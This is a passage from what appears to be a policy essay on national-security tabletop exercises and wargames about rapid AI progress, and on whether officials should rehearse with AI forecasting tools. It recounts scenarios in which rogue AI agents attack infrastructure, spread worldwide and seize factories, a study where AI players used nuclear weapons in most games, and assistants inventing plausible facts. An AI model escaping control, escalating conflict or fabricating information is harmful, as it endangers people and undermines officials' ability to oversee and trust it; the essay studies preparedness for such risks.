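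The format has changed little between scenarios. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the committee, then the players discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff and recommend what the president should do. There are two turns, and in the second the players receive new information, which is usually bad news. Players need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy people.

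In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. When the committee first meets, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are taking place around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to consider whether to take military action against the suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems.

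The players found that the right response depended on the culprit. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in a broad international coalition. If an AI was acting alone, the United States and China would have to cooperate at once to lock down their networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

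The second meeting is set a week later. The committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated, and nobody knows their goals.

In all four runs, players wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In two runs they argued about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the committee might be unable to contact the companies and foreign governments it needed.

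Players wanted a way to analyse an AI system quickly, find out who had built or controlled it, and tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted to know which machines and infrastructure they could safely shut down, and to have a detailed response plan ready. They said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for such a plan.

Other scenarios exposed different gaps. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of Two Moonshots in another *Infinite Potential* report. In this scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Players wanted to know whether such technical claims were true. In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of Viral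 Uplift, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. The 119 participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

### Exercises for governments and companies

Some exercises recruit mainly serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset.

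In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. The government then lost most of the leverage it had through its relationship with FlowGPT's developer. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had not agreed in advance what would count as one. They also could not reliably judge the model's risks themselves and had to depend on the developer's assessment.

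Other countries and agencies have held similar events. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with CIGI, the think tank that published *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). In May 2026 a retreat organised by RAND and Sunnylands (2026), a conference venue in California, included a "cyber surprise" exercise. Senior security officials from six US federal agencies attended, along with congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories.

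The US Army has held a tabletop exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise was set in 2027, during a cyber war that grew out of a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that kept adapting to the Army's defences. One question the exercise raised was whether people should be less involved in defensive decisions during a war than in peacetime. Officials can discuss that question in general terms, but how much they should delegate to an AI system also depends on how often it makes mistakes, and they would learn that better by working with it.

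Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are rehearsing for a public and political backlash after an AI disaster, according to an Axios report relayed in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack on a system such as banking or the internet. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, compares these exercises to the Pentagon's. The exercises focus on the companies' political survival rather than the technical emergency. Still, the players probably use AI every day, so organisers could observe whether people who rely on a tool in ordinary work also use it in a simulated crisis.

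### Real tools and imagined ones

The published accounts describe several kinds of help that players received or wanted.

| Exercise | Help that players had | Help that they imagined or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Game materials on a laptop or phone, and a facilitator | AI capabilities that their teams developed during the game |
| AI Futures Project | A person playing the AIs, and a facilitator | AIs that become more capable each round |
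| RAND's Robot Insurgency | An expert's briefing, and options from imaginary staff | Rapid analysis of AI systems, and attribution of attacks |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Intelligence reports, and the company's claim | A way to check claims about AI capabilities |
| European cabinet exercises | The developer's assessment of its own model | An independent way to evaluate the model |

None of these accounts mentions a working epistemic AI tool that players could ask for a forecast or an analysis. A player with a laptop could easily have asked a chatbot, but if organisers had made such a tool part of the game, they would probably have said so.

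Even the help players imagined was often not an AI tool. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted rapid analysis *of* AI, which human experts could provide, and many suggested partnerships with AI companies because these companies employ most of the specialists. Some players in every run called for AI to help defend computer networks, but a defensive system mainly acts on threats and does little to inform the committee.

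Robot Insurgency also leaves out the hardest part of using an attribution tool. In the first turn players don't know who was responsible, and in the second an expert tells them it was AI agents. They never have to decide what to do when a system puts the chance of Chinese involvement at 60% and the intelligence agencies disagree, as the committee might in a real crisis.

Players do practise other things that would help them use an aid. They learn what the main organisations want, and meet terms such as "open-weight model" before they need them in an emergency. They also practise noticing that they lack information. Someone who has asked "who did this?" in a simulation and received no answer may later be quicker to ask for a forecast or an analysis from whatever tool is available. But the lesson could go out of date. An official who remembers from a simulation that the government had no means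 of rapid analysis may not think to ask for such analysis after an agency has bought a tool that provides it.

These exercises may help most directly by showing organisations which aids to build. The Korean laboratory exercise led to a new test in this way, but organisations can also fail to fill a gap that an exercise reveals, as happened after the Hurricane Pam exercise. In RAND's runs of Robot Insurgency, players could wish for better analysis but did not have it. Smith and colleagues say later runs may provide it so that researchers can see how much it helps.

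### Who attends

Principals, like their staff, need practice, so it matters who takes part. Smith and colleagues list the backgrounds of the participants in their four runs.

| Players in Robot Insurgency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
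| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only seven of the 50 players were principals, and the table does not separate current principals from former ones. The report uses "principal" fairly broadly, since the most senior former post it names is deputy secretary. Some of the seven may never make such a decision again, though others could return under a later president.

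The players also varied greatly from run to run. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. RAND sought a range of people because it wanted ideas about what the country needs. Choosing players this way makes sense for finding gaps, but it is a poor way to prepare the people who will sit on the committee.

The European exercises reached officials closer to real decisions. Between 45 and 60 took part, but they played ministers rather than themselves. The ministers who would make the decisions therefore got no practice, as in the American nuclear exercises where a stand-in plays the president. The officials' experience could still be valuable, because senior officials brief ministers and would probably be the ones to present an AI forecast to them. Whether a minister listened would depend on the minister's relationship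 with the official, which the exercises did not test.

Intelligence Rising has mostly reached people outside government. Apart from five games at conferences, existing groups arranged all the sessions:

| Group that arranged the game | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
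| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no category for governments, although officials may have attended some of the games. In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Some of these trainees may advise ministers or run companies one day. By then, any AI tool they had practised with would be long out of date, so they would probably benefit more from learning the roles and concepts.

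In a takeoff, the leaders of AI companies would make some of the most important decisions, including whether to deploy a new system. If they take part in their companies' exercises, as Raw Story's account suggests, those exercises include more of the real decision-makers than most government exercises do. However, preparing for a political backlash gives them little practice in deciding whether a system is safe to release.

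### Learning to expect a race

One objection is that these exercises could make a dangerous future more likely. A player who has spent an afternoon racing against China may come to see a race as inevitable, and then support policies that help start one. A reader of *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* similarly worried that armed forces invited to such games would become excited by what the technology could do.

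The designs of some exercises are concerning. Intelligence Rising sets up race-like conditions, and Two Moonshots begins with a huge Chinese programme. The Montréal listing describes the aim as building "the most plausible branch of the future we can", which may encourage players to treat the result as a forecast. This adds to the general danger that vivid scenarios seem likelier than they are.

After years of facilitating Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more concerned that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept that China might win it, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. They may be right, and they had also watched real AI progress over the same period. But they had built the race into the game, so seeing it happen 43 times is not evidence of how likely it is. At most, it suggests how a race might unfold if leaders behaved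 like the players.

The designers reply that they are not trying to predict anything. Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness. Adler says the *AI 2027* exercise explores outcomes other than the two endings in the original forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they made AI progress in their game faster than they expected, partly so players would consider the possibility and partly so world politics would still look familiar at the end. In 2024 they wrote that this pace had proved surprisingly accurate. They also report that the games with good endings almost always involved cooperation, so a player could leave believing more strongly in treaties.

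Some evidence suggests that a race scenario does not push everyone towards the same response. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players seem to have formed much of their judgement before the exercise, although both groups were responding to a race that RAND had written into the scenario.

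The designers' reply is strongest for a programme with many scenarios, such as RAND's, but the variety helps researchers who watch all nine more than an official who has time for only one. That official may remember a two-hour session for years. Organisers could ask players before and after a session how likely they think a race between countries is, and compare any change in their answers with the change among similar people who played a different scenario. If one session shifts opinion a lot, it would be safer to give each official two short sessions with contrasting futures, such as a race and a stall in progress.

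## Putting AI tools into the exercises

Organisers of takeoff exercises could give players working AI tools for forecasting, scenario planning and analysis, so that officials have practised with them before a real crisis. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, the committee could ask a forecasting system who was behind the attacks, then decide whether the answer was certain enough to act on.

Nobody appears to have published this proposal in full. Forethought wants people to start using AI applications early but doesn't suggest doing so in exercises. RAND has considered adding better analysis to later runs, mainly to learn how much it would help. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that language models could help human players think through an opponent's likely responses, but they aim to improve wargames rather than to get officials used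 to AI. The proposal is therefore an inference from other fields, based on moderate evidence that practice makes people more likely to use an aid and on experiments in which people learned to doubt an aid after seeing it fail.

### Advisers, opponents and referees

AI can do several jobs in a wargame, but players practise with a decision aid only when the AI advises them. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a system called Snow Globe. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), it can do all the jobs below.

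| What the AI does | What human players can practise |
|---|---|
| Writes new events as the scenario unfolds | Responding to surprises |
| Plays an ally or an enemy | Bargaining with it or resisting it |
| Judges the results of moves | Living with the consequences of their decisions |
| Plays every side | Nothing, because no people take part |
| Advises a player | Asking for advice, checking it, and accepting or rejecting it |

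In a November 2025 wargame, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that ChatGPT's moves divided the players between those who wanted to stay assertive and those who urged restraint. The players faced a demanding opponent but got no practice in asking an AI for help, and Wolfe notes that the organisers did not design the game as training.

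Such games can still reveal weaknesses that matter for scenario-planning tools, which also use a language model to play foreign leaders. Experts on Russia found ChatGPT's version of the country too rational and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, perhaps because its instructions penalised escalation. By contrast, in a study by Kenneth Payne that Panda and Reddie discuss, AI models played nuclear crises against each other, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. An official who has seen both results has good reason to ask how a tool's designers set it up before believing its scenarios.

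### Approving a tool without using it

In 2019 CSIS held eight tabletop exercises about crises over Taiwan and North Korea, with nearly 150 participants. CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes how, in each exercise, a technical team proposed ways to gather intelligence and a policy team decided which to use. The policy teams approved an AI application for analysis 8 of the 9 times it was proposed, compared with 31 of 50 for drones. But they set conditions, including that operators already had high confidence in the AI and that it had been tested before the crisis.

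If real officials set the same conditions, they would refuse an untested tool in a crisis however good it was. This is a reason to test tools early, but technicians could do that without the officials. The policy teams generally mistrusted unfamiliar technology, but talking with the technical team often eased their worries about small satellites, so officials may not always need hands-on practice to accept a tool. The teams also feared that a drone in Chinese airspace would provoke China, and practice with the drone would not have changed that.

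Nobody in these tabletop exercises used the AI application, so the votes show only that people liked its description. CSIS did not design the exercises to produce repeatable measurements.

The US Army's April 2026 exercise about an AI-driven cyber war was also about choosing tools. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the organisers asked 14 technology executives which existing AI capabilities could help the Army's network defenders. The Army hopes to pilot promising ones within 30 to 90 days. The defenders might rehearse with the tools during those pilots, but the half-day discussion gave them no practice.

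### Six players with an assistant each

The closest published example of the proposal is a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel held in April 2025. Six players, each with an AI assistant, planned a group response to a geopolitical crisis. Players first chose their assistant's character, such as an "Aggressor" that favored forceful options or a "Strategist" that focused on the long term. They then used the assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations.

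In an earlier trial run, several players asked their assistants about real events, as they might have asked ChatGPT. The small model behind the assistants was poor at this, and some players became frustrated. For the April game, the organisers switched to a larger model and wrote a guide with sample questions. The frustration did no harm in a trial run, but in a crisis it might have led people to abandon the tool. The players' frustration also suggests that using one AI tool every day can give people the wrong expectations of another.

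All six players used their assistants often, but this is weak evidence that they would think of using one in a crisis, since the assistants were the point of the game. In the survey afterwards, the average rating was a favourable 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested an option they had not considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

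Every respondent also agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". The scenario used countries with invented names, and the assistants made up plausible details about them. Brennan and colleagues regard this as a benefit in wargames, because the AI has to improvise. But players can't catch false statements about a country that doesn't exist, and may end up trusting the assistant too much. Only one player, who had far more experience writing prompts than the others, explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

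### Maven, from exercise to war

The US military has gone much further with Maven Smart System. The system combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets, and helps staff choose weapons and get approval to fire. Maven is mainly a targeting system, though its image analysis also helps people establish facts.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now take place three times a year. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the companies applied the lessons to the next version. The exercises progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. With Maven,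 a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

Soldiers also seem to have learned when to distrust the system. One recalled thinking at first that it didn't work. With experience, operators came to rely on the algorithms but switched them off when they noticed accuracy dropping. That is warranted reliance, although the evidence comes mainly from interviews with people involved in the project, and nobody has published how many errors the operators missed.

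US Central Command (Centcom), which is responsible for the Middle East, began a similar series called Digital Falcon Oasis around January 2023. One exercise that year tested whether digital tools could help staff deal with 1,000 or more threats in 24 hours, according to *‘Everything you see is live’ as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (Defense One, 2023), written by two Centcom officials. Centcom had held about three rounds when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. In DefenseScoop's *What’s next for Centcom’s Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series*, the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, says that staff immediately used the targeting tools they had worked on most, and that adoption "literally doubled overnight". Staff rejected some other tools as not ready for real operations.

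The rise in users at Centcom is the best example of people taking AI tools from exercises into a real crisis, but it has more than one explanation. If the number of users doubled, about half of them had not been using the tools the day before. They may have practised in the exercises, as advocates of rehearsal would expect. If they had not, they turned to an unrehearsed tool because of the crisis, which counts against the claim that people will only use a tool in a crisis if they have rehearsed with it. Centcom could probably find out by comparing its exercise attendance lists with its login records.

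The tools had other advantages too. Moore says the word "exercise" no longer fits the series, because staff now use the same software every day. General Erik Kurilla, Centcom's commander at the time, had championed Maven when he led the 18th Airborne Corps. Moore calls him "the power user" of the applications, and few ministers will know a forecasting tool that well.

Everyday use makes the more recent evidence even harder to interpret. When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped its forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Centcom had rehearsed at that scale in 2023, but by the time of the attack tens of thousands of people were also using Maven in their everyday work. In September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users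 above 100,000, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

The war also showed that using AI tools heavily does not guarantee using them well. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites media reports of American involvement that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings. If the reports are right, years of practice had made the targeting process very fast without ensuring that people caught its mistakes.

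The exercises' goals may be part of the reason. Kurilla judged progress in Scarlet Dragon by targeting efficiency, and Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a team of 20 made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Organisers of an exercise for ministers could make the same mistake if they counted how often players consulted the forecasting tool but not how often they were right to follow it.

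### Keeping the players' own thinking

A foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's sketches valued scenario planning for the discussion it creates, and saw dangers in automating it. Decision-makers might get worse at imagining futures, come to feel that future generations are less real, and consider fewer options because people with relevant knowledge were no longer involved.

Giving the players an AI tool is less risky than replacing the exercise with one, because the same people still meet and argue. They may still consider fewer options, since a tired committee could easily accept the four that the AI lists. Organisers could ask players to write down their own options before consulting the tool. In the Snow Globe game the assistants mostly seemed to add ideas, but if they give every team the same ones, a government that holds many exercises may end up with less variety.

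Time is a more practical problem. RAND's sessions last two hours, so five four-minute consultations would take a sixth of the session. Organisers could set aside another day to train players on the tool, or seat an analyst with the committee to run it. Many principals would probably rely on an analyst in a real crisis anyway.

### Salesmanship

A company that supplies the tool for an exercise has an interest in making it look good. Probasco saw company engineers working beside soldiers in Scarlet Dragon, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. This improved the software, but the exercises also let companies demonstrate their abilities to an important customer, and some worked at a loss to take part. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command said that none of his 19 takeaways from the April 2026 exercise was a specific product. That is reassuring, although firms that sell cyber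 defence were there advising the Army on what would help.

Maven's managers used some safeguards that organisers of takeoff exercises could copy. They sometimes gave competing companies the same task, dropped some suppliers, and hired a separate firm to test the software continuously. In a takeoff exercise, someone other than the supplier should choose the problems and plant the errors. The organisers should also tell players how the tool performed on cases the supplier did not choose.

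### Real tools in an invented world

A forecasting tool that searches the news will find no trace of a fictional attack on Los Angeles, and may well conclude that it didn't happen. The Defense One article called live data essential and warned that without it, operators would be slow to adopt digital tools and "quick to abandon them in a crisis". This is a reason to doubt that practice on invented data would carry over to a real emergency.

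Organisers have at least three ways round this, all imperfect. They could restrict the tool to a prepared file of invented reports mixed with real background documents. Players could then ask which reports contradict each other, and the organisers would know the right answer. This takes a lot of preparation, though Panda and Reddie think language models could write much of the material. Players could also use the tool with live data to answer questions the scenario doesn't affect, such as how many hospital beds a state has. Or they could practise forecasting separately, on real events whose outcomes will soon be known, and use the scenario only to practise deciding what to do with a forecast.

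Even with a prepared file, a forecast that comes true may only have matched the script. Organisers should remind players of this before they start to trust the tool.

### Losing access to the tool

Officials may practise with a tool they can't use when a crisis comes. Maven's language functions depended on Anthropic's Claude, the first leading AI model on classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over restrictions on Claude's use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models within six months. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that replacing Claude on classified systems was not easy.

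An agency can reduce this risk by practising with two tools from different companies, preferably on the network it would use in an emergency. Some questions may still be too secret to include in an exercise. For example, a president may not want even trusted staff to see which options he asks an AI to compare.

In a takeoff, players may also have reason to distrust the AI tool itself. It could run on the model that caused the crisis, or its developer could be asking the government for money, as the company in RAND's Two Moonshots does. In Robot Insurgency, rogue agents have spread through the world's computer systems, so the committee could hardly assume that its own assistant was safe. Organisers could announce halfway through a session that someone may have compromised the tool. Players would then have to decide whether to keep using it, switch to another or work without one.

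### A trial with 84 teams

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for experimental wargames. Their rules are simple enough that researchers can run them dozens or hundreds of times and vary one thing, such as whether players have AI decision support. Such a game would show how AI advice changes decisions about nuclear weapons. To test the effect of rehearsal, researchers would need to have only some teams practise with the tool beforehand, then give it to every team in the game.

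The trial could work like this:

1. Every team receives the same short written introduction to the tool, so that both groups know it exists.
2. Researchers randomly assign half the teams to play a first scenario with the tool. The other half play the same scenario without it.
3. Three months later, all the teams face a different scenario under a new facilitator. The tool is on a laptop in the room, next to reference books and a telephone line to experts, and the facilitator doesn't mention it.
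4. The software records each question and when the team asked it, while observers note what the team decides.

The main result would be the share of teams in each group that consulted the tool before their final decision. Suppose the true rates are 60% with practice and 30% without, as in the invented example of 200 teams near the start. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% level of significance. The number of teams they need in each group is then:

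[1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The result is 84 teams in total, or about 98 with a correction for small samples. If practice raised use only from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 163 teams per group, or 326 in total, to detect the effect.

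Girven counted 52 runs of RAND's exercises in about a year. At that pace, the trial would take more than three years, because each of the 84 teams plays twice, which makes 168 sessions. Shenk and colleagues had about 12 participants in each run of Viral Uplift. Teams of that size would require about 1,000 people and 4,000 hours of their time, compared with the 1,400 hours that Girven reported. With teams of four, 336 people would be enough. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, so an organisation like it could run a trial this large. Its past runs can't replace the trial, because nobody assigned teams to practise with a tool.

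Finding enough senior people would be harder. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, 7 of the 50 players were principals, and a trial with 1,000 players would need 140 to match that share. All the senior officials in the European exercises would fill only about four or five teams of 12. Most players in a trial would therefore have to be junior officials, analysts or students.

### Counting good overrides

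Researchers could measure how long each team took to consult the tool after the first event where it could have helped. They should count teams that never used it as slower than all the others. If they left those teams out, a group in which only two teams used the tool, both quickly, would look excellent.

Correct overrides are harder to count, because a team can override a wrong answer only if it has used the tool. At the rates above, only about 13 unpractised teams would use it, compared with 25 practised ones. The 13 might also be unusually keen on AI, so comparing them with the 25 would no longer be a fair test of practice. Researchers could solve this by adding a final stage after they have counted voluntary use. Every team would receive the same answers from the tool, including some planted errors, and decide which to follow. Researchers would then score both over-reliance and under-reliance.

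Teams that practised with the tool might also guess that the organisers want them to use it again. A new facilitator and the other sources of help in the room would make this guess less likely, but not impossible.

A third group could spend the same two hours using the tool for ordinary office work, to test whether practice in a crisis scenario adds anything. Comparing this group with teams that never used the tool would take another 42 teams. But if the rate were 50% after everyday use and 60% after rehearsal, researchers would need nearly 400 teams per group to detect the difference. A trial of realistic size could show that some kind of practice helps, but it could detect a difference between the two kinds of practice only if that difference were large.

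### From the trial to a real crisis

Even a clear result would come from a second simulation, where players would know that researchers were watching and that nobody would die if they chose badly. In a real crisis, they might be more frightened, sleep less and answer to a superior who dislikes the tool. They might also search harder for help, as Centcom's staff apparently did in October 2023. The difference between the groups could therefore be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

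The trial would also use a three-month gap and probably only one version of the tool, so it could not show how much of the effect of practice remains after three years, several new versions and a change of minister.

Researchers could learn something about real events if they recruited existing offices rather than groups of strangers. After the trial, they could keep comparing the randomly assigned groups by following them through real incidents, such as cyberattacks and supply failures, and checking the tool's logs. But if ten such incidents a year each involved a different office, collecting 84 would take more than eight years, and the agency would almost certainly have replaced the tool by then.
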